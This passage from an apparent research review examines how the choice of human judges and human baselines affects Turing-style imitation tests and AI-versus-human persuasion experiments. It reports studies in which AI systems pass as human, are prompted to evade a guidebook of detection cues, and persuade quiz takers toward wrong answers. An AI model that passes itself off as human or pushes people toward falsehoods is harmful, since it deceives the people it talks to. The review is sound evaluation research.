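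GPT-5 won 59.3% of its 150 games, LLaMa won 55.6% of 151, and ELIZA won 16.8% of 95. Both modern models passed. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was borderline statistically significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons, and LLaMa's lead was not significant. Age, education, AI knowledge and chatbot use again did not predict who judged well.

LLaMa and ELIZA appeared in both Prolific experiments. In the longer games, LLaMa's win rate was 9 points lower and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. Both drops are what one would expect if extra time helps judges, though either could be chance. Even if the extra time caused all of LLaMa's drop, tripling the time changed its win rate only about half as much as switching between students and Prolific workers did. An evaluation that reports its time limit but not its judge population may omit the more important factor.

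### Reading transcripts instead of asking questions

Another way to change the judges is to have new people judge the same conversations. This keeps the witnesses the same, which removes the biggest problem with comparing the students and the workers. But the new judges can't ask their own questions, which may put them at a disadvantage.

Two studies from the San Diego group show how easily that disadvantage is confounded with a change in the population of judges. For *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues had 109 undergraduates each read 50 of 500 transcripts from an earlier test, in which an interrogator talked to a single witness and decided whether it was a human or an AI system. The original interrogators had been right in 64.8% of these games, and the readers were right 48.6% of the time. The best version of GPT-4 had passed for human in 51% of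 the live games. The readers judged it human 78% of the time, compared with 58% for real people.

The live interrogators, who asked their own questions, were 16.2 percentage points more accurate than the readers. Rathi and colleagues point out that the interrogators had come to the test through social media, while the readers were students. The gap could therefore be due to reading instead of asking, or to differences between the two groups of people.

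A follow-up, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), removed that difference by drawing interrogators and readers from the same student population. The two halves of the study ran in alternating blocks so that they would not differ in timing either. In the live test, 111 participants produced 616 conversations, and another 50 students read 50 transcripts each.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
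|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | Recruited through social media | Undergraduates |
| Transcript readers | Undergraduates | Undergraduates |
| Interrogators' accuracy | 64.8% | 64% |
| Readers' accuracy | 48.6% | 60% |
| Readers' agreement with the interrogators | 55% | 68% |

The gap fell from 16.2 points to 4, which was not statistically significant. Readers were slightly better than interrogators at recognising humans (73% against 71%) but worse at recognising AI systems (53% against 60%). These figures give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.8 for interrogators and 0.7 for readers. Readers were also somewhat more inclined to say "human" whatever they were reading.

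The agreement figures support the idea that population matters. Two people guessing at random between two equally common answers agree half the time, so the 55% in 2024 was barely above chance. The students in 2025 agreed with the student interrogators noticeably more often. *Judging the Judges* suggests that people from the same background have similar ideas of how humans and AI systems talk. A student reading another student's conversation may also find the questions more useful because they are the ones they would have asked.

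But judges who agree can still be wrong. The readers judged one version of GPT-4o, told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, to be human 84% of the time. Similar people can share a mistaken idea as easily as a correct one, so high agreement among judges from one population is weak evidence that they are right.

The two studies are hard to compare for other reasons too. The 2025 study used a newer model, different prompts and different conversations, and nearly two-thirds of its witnesses were AI systems, compared with half in 2024. Any of these differences might have narrowed the gap. Neither study gave the same transcripts to two groups of readers, which would have been a cleaner test of the effect of population. The fall from 16.2 points to 4 suggests such an effect, but it shows most clearly that the 2024 result should not be treated as a general measure of how much asking questions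 helps.

### Finnish judges and a failed prediction

Students and paid workers in the United States have much in common, including English, a language chatbots have been trained on extensively. *Cultural Competence in Context*, published in September 2026, reports a test run in Finnish, with Finnish judges who were expected to do better. The prediction, made before the test, was that they would identify the AI system more often than chance.

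They had good reasons. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Everyday spoken Finnish is also very different from formal written Finnish, and public texts may not represent it well. Finns use AI a lot, so many of them should know how it writes. Earlier research had even found that Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland struggled to pass as majority Finns in an imitation game.

The participants came from a Tampere University database and played for 30 to 100 minutes. Each sent written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers together. The researchers had the model write its own instructions so that their skill at writing prompts wouldn't affect the result. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's, which removed length as a clue.

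The prediction failed, as the judges gave 17 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided. The researchers score such results with an *identification ratio*, the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. A perfect panel gets 1 and a guessing panel gets 0. The Finnish panel got 1/36, or 0.03.

With only 36 final verdicts, that figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, or from 35% to 68% correct if an undecided verdict counts as half right. The true figure could be as low as the paid workers' score against LLaMa in San Diego or higher than the students' score. The test gives no sign that Finnish judges are better, but it is too small to rule that out.

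The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. Judges also gave a verdict after each exchange, and the researchers sorted these 178 verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge used. When judges relied on the language of the answers, their wrong verdicts clearly outnumbered their right ones, for a ratio of −0.35. The ratio was 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. It was 0.29 when they looked for known habits or limits of AI systems, though that figure comes from only 24 exchanges.

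The language cue failed because the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and ChatGPT could write it. Half of the judges began with language. The researchers had expected this cue to expose the model, but it helped the model pass, which looks like a failure of readout. Local knowledge can help a judge, as it may have helped the San Diego students, but it can also lead a judge to trust a cue that no longer works.

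The Finnish result can't show how much the change of country mattered, because other things changed too. The model was newer than those tested in San Diego, the prompt was different, the games were longer, and the participants answered questions while asking their own. A fair comparison would use the same model and procedure with Finnish and American judges.

### A larger panel

The Finnish study's most obvious weakness is its small size. *Turing-like tests for language and vision*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, involved far more people. According to a summary on Frontier, a site that indexes new research, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

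The human judges labelled AI-written captions as AI 46% of the time and AI conversations as AI 47% of the time. These percentages cover only the AI material, so they can't show whether the judges were guessing. If the judges also labelled 46% of the human captions as AI, they could not tell the two apart. If they labelled only 20% of the human captions as AI, their d' would be about 0.7, similar to that of the transcript readers in San Diego.

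A panel of 1,916 judges gives a much more precise average than a panel of 36, but the average still applies only to the kind of people the researchers recruited.

Most of the judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues looked at a single response or a finished conversation, but the researchers also ran a live test in which judges questioned a human and an AI system. These judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, every time, but did not always identify Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with its safeguards disabled. If the researchers had tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judges would have seemed impossible to fool. Likewise, catching ELIZA shows that a panel is paying attention, but not that it can recognise a more capable system.

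## What expert interrogators can and cannot do

The judges in San Diego and Finland were not experts. Experts might have identified the AI systems more often, depending on their kind of expertise. A judge may know a great deal about the subject of a conversation, or about how AI systems work, but have no practice at spotting AI-written text.

### Psychiatrists and a simulated patient

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes how they tested it on experts. Eight psychiatrists each used a teletype to interview PARRY and a real hospital patient with paranoia. The researchers then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, chosen at random from professional directories, and asked which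 patient was the machine.

Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Psychiatrists knew little about computers, so the researchers also asked 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Neither group showed any sign of doing better than chance, though samples this small can't rule out a modest ability (the 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists reaches 67%).

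Clinical training may even have worked in PARRY's favour, because an expert in paranoia could attribute the program's mistakes to the illness. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) includes comments the interviewers recorded as they worked, before they learned that one patient might be a program. One psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that the reply did not follow, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

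The researchers also made a version of PARRY that ignored the questions and gave its stock replies at random. Only 34 of 69 psychiatrists identified it as the machine. Yet on separate rating scales, psychiatrists scored both versions of PARRY as more bizarre than the real patients and worse at understanding language. As a group, they noticed a difference in the transcripts but did not connect it with a machine. Colby acknowledged that experts might identify the machine if they did the interviewing themselves.

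Professionals today often struggle to recognise AI text in their own fields. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not tell AI-written personal statements from human ones. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study in which experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at spotting AI text among good student essays, but not among weak ones. Perhaps the experienced teachers knew student essays well but did not expect an AI system to write badly.

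### Five people who could tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found much better judges by looking for skilled individuals. They hired freelancers through Upwork to read news and magazine articles of under 1,000 words and label each one as human or AI. A batch contained 30 published articles and 30 that a language model had written for the same headlines. The freelancers did not see the headlines.

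Five people with varied backgrounds judged the first batch. Four did about as well as guessing. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, correctly identified 29 of the 30 AI articles and mistook one human-written article for AI.

The researchers then recruited ten more people who used language models often, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each judged five articles that at least three of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten got four or more right and went on to the full batch, where four of them reached the required 90%.

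These four and the original editor became the "experts", who judged 300 articles in all. Nobody told them which answers were wrong. The table shows the share of AI articles each expert caught.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | Human articles wrongly called AI, all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
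| Expert 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Expert 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

The experts' majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles. Results on the first 60 overstate the experts' accuracy because the researchers used those articles to choose them, but the vote was also right on 239 of the 240 that followed.

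Individually, the experts were right between 79% and 96% of the time, with an average of 91%. Much of the near-perfect score came from voting. If five judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the chance that most of them are right is:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

For p = 0.91, this is about 99%. An evaluation using one such expert would be considerably less reliable than the headline figure suggests.

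The experts' mistakes varied because they looked for different things. They cited vocabulary most often (in 53% of their explanations), especially words that AI systems overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure was next (36%), including lists of exactly three items, followed by grammar and punctuation (25%) and a lack of originality (24%). Some experts noticed that everyone quoted in an article spoke the same way. Only one noticed the names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

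Paraphrasing the AI articles sentence by sentence barely affected the experts' accuracy. The researchers also paid the experts to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. As a group, the panel still classified every article correctly, though with less confidence. Individual results varied. Expert 3 missed all 30 AI articles because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Expert 1 caught most of them but also labeled 23% of the human-written articles in that batch as AI-generated.

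The four non-experts labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human articles as AI-generated. They were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI writing, and they expected human writing to be more grammatical, when in fact the AI writing was.

### Why using AI a lot is not enough

These results seem to conflict with the San Diego exit survey, in which chatbot use and AI knowledge did not consistently predict accuracy. Milička and colleagues also found no significant effect of how often people used AI. Even the San Diego group's results have varied. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting AI. (Good judges may also have enjoyed the game more and kept playing.)

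Much of the conflict arises because the researchers looked at different kinds of experience. The surveys measured how often people used AI, whereas Russell and colleagues recruited people who edited its prose. One of their four non-experts worked in finance and operations and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily, but not for writing. Even frequent use of a chatbot for tasks like spreadsheet formulas gives people little practice at noticing its style.

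The null results are also imprecise. Milička and colleagues measured AI use on an eight-point scale. Among people without feedback, a daily user's odds of a right answer could be anywhere from half to 2.6 times those of someone who never used AI (95% confidence interval). If the non-user were right 50% of the time, the daily user could be right 32% to 73% of the time. Everyday exposure might therefore help somewhat, but it is unlikely to make an average person perform as well as the five experts.

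Editing practice is a more promising explanation, although the numbers are small. Counting the original editor, five of the eleven people with that background qualified as experts, and none of the four without it did. If background made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that all five experts came from the group of eleven. Editing practice also doesn't guarantee skill, since the other six did not qualify. The five-article screening may have rejected some able judges, because someone who is right 80% of the time would fail it about a quarter of the time.

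Feedback has the strongest evidence for improving judges' accuracy at detecting AI text, from a randomised experiment by Milička and colleagues. Brief instruction seems to help less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%. The five experts received no feedback during the study, but their jobs may have given them something similar. An editor who works on AI drafts sees thousands of examples and knows that AI wrote them.

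Selecting judges by past accuracy finds good ones without explaining how they became good. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes running imitation tests this way, with one phase to identify the best judges and another to test chatbots against them. The first phase has to be long enough to rule out luck. Fewer than one in a billion people guessing at random would get 54 of 60 articles right. Even a long screening can go out of date, as it did for Expert 3, who passed and then failed badly on a newer model.

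The evidence supports training judges with feedback and choosing them by their record. It can't separate the effect of editing practice from talent or from whatever leads people to take up editing. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to edit AI text for several months and others not to, then test both groups.

### Newer models and live conversations

Apparently, no published study has tested comparable human experts on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from AI judges. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. AI prose therefore still contains plenty of clues, but human experts may not know the current ones. *StoryScope* (2026) notes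 that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em-dashes, a familiar sign of AI writing, and that in earlier work, training a model to mimic human style cut detection rates for creative writing from 97% to 3%.

We also don't know how well the experts' skill would carry over to interrogation. They read polished articles of about 700 words, which gave them many chances to spot an overused word or a suspicious quotation. The San Diego interrogators saw only a few short messages, and some of the models used slang, which had misled Expert 3. However, an interrogator can ask for whatever would help them decide, and an editor might think of better requests than a student would.

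### Tests that specify demanding judges

Two well-known proposals try to make the imitation test harder. One settles a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a computer to pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who does not. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, a computer and three humans, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer must meet two conditions:

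- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank at least equals that of two of the three humans.

The interviews are long, but the judges need no particular expertise. A committee of three picks them using "its best judgment". Kurzweil and Kapor (or their representatives) hold two of the seats and choose the third member together. With so few judges, the committee's choice can greatly affect the result. If each judge independently has a probability f of taking the computer for a human, the computer meets the first condition with probability 3f² − 2f³, which is 22% when f is 30% and 78% when f is 70%.

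The other proposal appears in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of conversation. "Informed" means that all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of current AI systems and how they fail. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI system and the human witnesses do their best to prove themselves human. In October 2025, the forecasters estimated that an AI would first pass the test in May 2029.

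The expertise this test requires may not be the most useful kind. An AI researcher would qualify as informed, but the freelance editors who caught nearly every AI article might not, unless they could also explain how the systems work. A panel chosen partly for its record of spotting AI would probably be harder to fool than one chosen for technical knowledge alone.

The pass mark is also fairly lenient. At least half of the judges must rate the AI system as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, this means half the judges must rank it above at least one of them. The system would still pass if the other half all correctly ranked it as the least human of the six. Judges guessing at random would rank it last only one time in six.

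### Skilled judges or ordinary ones

The argument for expert judges is that they test whether any difference is detectable. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue for experienced evaluators, longer conversations and access to the internet and other AI systems. By the same reasoning, judges would be allowed to use the best detection software available. The rules of Kurzweil's bet forbid this, because they define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even one outside the body. The bet is therefore about what unaided people can detect, and an AI system could pass its test even if software could easily identify the system as a machine.

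Average judges are better than experts for predicting what happens when ordinary people meet the system. A bank worried about chatbots that impersonate its staff needs to know how many of its customers would be fooled, and a panel of skilled editors can't tell it that. Even tests with lay interrogators may underestimate the number, because the interrogators know that one of the witnesses is a machine and are trying to find it, while the bank's customers would usually have no such warning.

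## Persuasion tests: which humans the AI is compared with

An imitation test needs a human competitor, but researchers can measure how far an AI system moves people's opinions without one. They need human persuaders only to claim that AI is more persuasive than humans, and the size of the AI's lead then depends on whom they recruit.

### How to calculate a persuasion effect

The simplest measure of persuasion, the persuadee's agreement after the conversation minus their agreement before it, also includes changes unrelated to persuasion. For example, people who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time. The control group's ratings should drift in the same way, so researchers measure effects against them.

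Suppose researchers randomly assign people to three groups, and average agreement starts at 45 in each group. It rises to 60 after a conversation with an AI system, 55 after one with a human persuader and 47 in the control group. Compared with the control group, the AI's effect is 13 points and the human's is 8, so the AI's effect is 5 points larger.

The control group's result doesn't affect the AI's lead in points, because (60 − 47) − (55 − 47) is just 60 − 55, but it does affect the ratio. Here the AI is 13/8, or about 1.6, times as persuasive as the human. If the control group had risen to 52, the AI would be 8/3, or about 2.7, times as persuasive with the same 5-point lead. Claims that AI is "three times as persuasive" therefore need more care than claims about a lead in points.

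Hackenburg and colleagues calculate their effects with a regression model that predicts final agreement from the type of conversation partner, the person's initial agreement, the policy under discussion and the number of conversations the person has already had. The model also allows for some persuaders being consistently better than others. Without that allowance, it would treat the 1,030 conversations held by 56 debaters as if each involved a different debater, and the average would look more precise than it is.

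An effect of 10 points means average agreement moved 10 points, not that 10% of people changed sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares such a shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

### Early comparisons with crowd workers

Much of the early research compared AI with people recruited from crowdwork sites. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) warn that messages from non-experts on these sites can be poor, and collected messages from professional political consultants instead. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, kept the crowd workers but paid them for success, because unmotivated opponents may make an AI system look better than it is. Persuadees chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader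 was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 59.9% when the persuader was human.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). But the results varied a lot, and chance could explain only about a quarter of the variation. Differences in AI model, topic and format seemed to explain most of the rest, though with only 12 results this may be luck. The researchers did not record who the human persuaders were, so their analysis can't show how much of the variation came from differences in the persuaders' skill.

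Two experiments on charity appeals come closer to isolating the effect of the human baseline. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short social media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and 16 students with training in behavioural science wrote the other half. In the second, the researchers reused the AI's posts but replaced the students' posts with ones by 164 online workers, who competed for $10 prizes and wrote some of their posts for people like themselves.

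| Human writers | Average share of bonus to each AI post | Average share to each human post |
|---|---|---|
| Students trained in behavioural science | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Online workers competing for prizes | 13.3% | 10.5% |

The AI's lead was almost twice as large against the online workers, which suggests that prizes and familiarity with the audience did not make up for their lack of training. But the readers were also new, and the two leads are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

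Experienced debaters have given AI closer competition. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched 20 of them against Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from the San Diego imitation test, in 100 written debates. Five raters judged each debate, and the model won 51.2% of the verdicts. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average quality scores. But the raters were mostly deciding who had argued better, rather than who had persuaded them.

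### Five groups of human persuaders

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published the most thorough test of the human baseline, which they revised in November. Its four preregistered experiments cover 18,978 conversations and used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table gives the results for political attitudes.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
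|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers (132) | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
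| Coached debaters (43 of the 56) | £30 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £10 per conversation | 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 25 earlier conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The random workers were paid the same as participants in earlier crowd-worker research, so the first row shows roughly the result the usual baseline would have given. Against the strongest opponents, the AI's lead was half as large but still clearly above zero (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7).

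The tournament winners came from the same website as the random workers. Over three weeks, 1,154 workers competed in four elimination rounds, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. These winners moved opinions about 50% more than the random workers did. Selection probably contributed to this difference, but the winners also had more practice and much more to gain.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on the ten policies that every group had to argue for. Even with that advantage and paid research time, they were only about a point more persuasive than the tournament winners, a difference that could be due to chance. The canvassers earned by far the highest hourly rate and did no better than the tournament winners. Readers therefore can't judge the strength of a human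 baseline from the participants' pay or titles.

### Coaching the debaters

The AI systems also had an advantage in preparation. The researchers told them to concentrate on supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. That research involved nearly 77,000 people, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. The debaters received no feedback on how persuasive they had been in their practice conversations.

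In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them any more persuasive.

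The table makes coaching look even less useful than it may have been, because its last two rows are calculated differently. The 4.6 uses the AI's results from three experiments, while the 4.1 uses only the experiment in which the coached debaters took part. By the second method, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points, so the gap narrowed by 1.9. About 1.0 point of that came from the debaters improving, and the rest apparently came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

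A few people could also have matched the AI without it showing in their group's average. The researchers estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. But each person had few conversations (about 18 per debater and eight per random worker in the first experiment), so the method pulls each estimate towards the group average, which would make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary than they were. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16. The study therefore offers no good evidence that anyone in it beat the AI, although it had too few conversations per person to rule that out.

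### Holding the AI to human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the target every day:

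new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and M is the average length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits made it 4.2 points less persuasive and cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims therefore seems to have mattered more than whether they were true.

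The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The reported increase after coaching implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, less than half as many as the slowed-down AI. Yet the two were equally persuasive, so the debaters must have been doing something else well.

Whether slowing the AI makes the comparison fairer depends on the question. The slower version is the better test of whether AI has better arguments or a better sense of what will move a particular person, and it had no detectable advantage over the best-prepared humans. For someone choosing between a chatbot and a team of human campaigners for a text-based campaign, the full-speed version is more relevant, because no campaign would slow down its own chatbot. The limits remove the AI's ability to write a long, relevant reply in a second, which is a large part of what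 it can do.

But the full-speed comparison slowed the humans down a little. Neither side could paste text, a rule that kept AI-written answers out of the human conversations, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. In a real text-based campaign, a human could paste in a paragraph prepared weeks earlier. The study did not test whether the debaters could close the gap by getting faster in this way. The experiment also made messages shorter and waits longer at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

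### Canvassers and real donations

Debaters practise winning arguments, which may be a different skill from changing a stranger's mind, so for the third experiment the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. These canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations. The AI still led by 5.9 points. Perhaps skills learned in face-to-face conversation don't transfer well to typing, or the policies picked by debaters didn't suit canvassers.

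The fourth experiment gave the canvassers a more familiar task. Eighteen of them, from the firm AppcoUK, asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

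Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as AI being nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-pence lead (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1 pence), because the control group had only 341 people. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio would vary greatly across that range.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the result may not carry over to real donations, because the stakes were fractions of a pound. AppcoUK's record supports the objection. Its 22,583 donors gave an average of about £36.50, and people presumably think harder about that sum than about a bonus they have just received. Still, fundraising was the canvassers' trade and their firm knew the charity well, yet they did worse relative to the AI than they had on politics.

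### When the lead was smaller

The AI's lead was statistically significant on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers defined by characteristics such as age and politics. The lead was smaller among people who already agreed with the policy and among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). Better-informed people may have already heard many of the AI's facts.

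The AI's lead also shrank with time. In September 2026, 2,782 persuadees from the three political experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This reduced the AI's lead from 5.6 points to 1.5. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An evaluation that measures attitudes immediately after the conversation will therefore show a larger lead than one that measures them months later, even with the same persuaders.

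### Which humans are still missing

Commentators have drawn different conclusions from these results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes them to show AI beating "the best humans we can find", but doubts that the advantage carries over to the real world. Linch thinks AI is probably more persuasive overall than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. Linch counts people like Bill Clinton talking politics in person or Henry Kissinger negotiating as the best human persuaders, and nobody like that took part.

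The evidence doesn't fully support Tadepalli's description. The debaters had succeeded in competitions with their own rules, and they barely outperformed online workers who had won a three-week tournament. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. But Linch's lower estimate doesn't conflict with the finding that AI beat debaters and canvassers in typed chats, because the estimate covers much more than conversation, including building relationships and influencing large audiences.

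The experiments also tested only part of what professional persuaders do. All the conversations took place in text, with paid participants in the UK. A canvasser normally has to get people to stop and listen first, which Simon argues is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Here, the researchers supplied the audience. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a friend or a family doctor.

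## Persuasion tests: who is being persuaded

In a persuasion test, the score is the change in the judge's own opinion, so it depends on how easily the judge changes their mind as well as on how well the persuader argues. The same AI system might shift one group's opinions by 12 points and a more stubborn group's by only 6.

Comparing AI with humans removes only part of this problem. Suppose human persuaders move the first group by 8 points and the stubborn group by 4, while the AI moves them by 12 and 6. The AI is 1.5 times as persuasive as the humans in both groups, but it leads by 4 points in the first and 2 in the second. Humans would come out ahead in the stubborn group only if that group resisted AI more than it resisted people, perhaps because it distrusts AI.

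### How sure people are to begin with

Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point agreement scale can rise by only 10 points. If an AI system would otherwise have moved that person by 15 points and a human persuader by 10, both score 10 and the AI's lead disappears. This ceiling effect can be mistaken for resistance to persuasion.

Researchers can also make people look easy to persuade by asking about things they are unsure of. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and said how confident they were. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. For the last conversation, the researchers chose a question the student had answered with little confidence (21% on average), and GPT-4.5 argued for the other answer. It persuaded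 79% of the students.

Many of those students might have switched anyway. The researchers estimated the chance of a random switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence from 0 to 1, so the chance ranges from zero for a student who is certain to 50% for one with no confidence. The average for these questions was 40%, which makes the 79% less impressive. The students' confidence also shifted by 33 points towards GPT-4.5's answer, compared with about 10 points in similar studies. Jones and colleagues think the students' low starting confidence may be part of the reason.

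### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues measured persuasion with a quiz, which makes it easier to see how quiz takers' knowledge limits a persuader's influence. They recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two answers to choose from. Some questions were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

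A control group of 180 people took the quiz alone. The others discussed every question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or a wrong one, and the quiz taker did not know which. The researchers measured *compliance*, the share of answers that matched the one the persuader argued for.

| Persuader's task | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with humans | Claude's lead in points |
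|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |
| Argue for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

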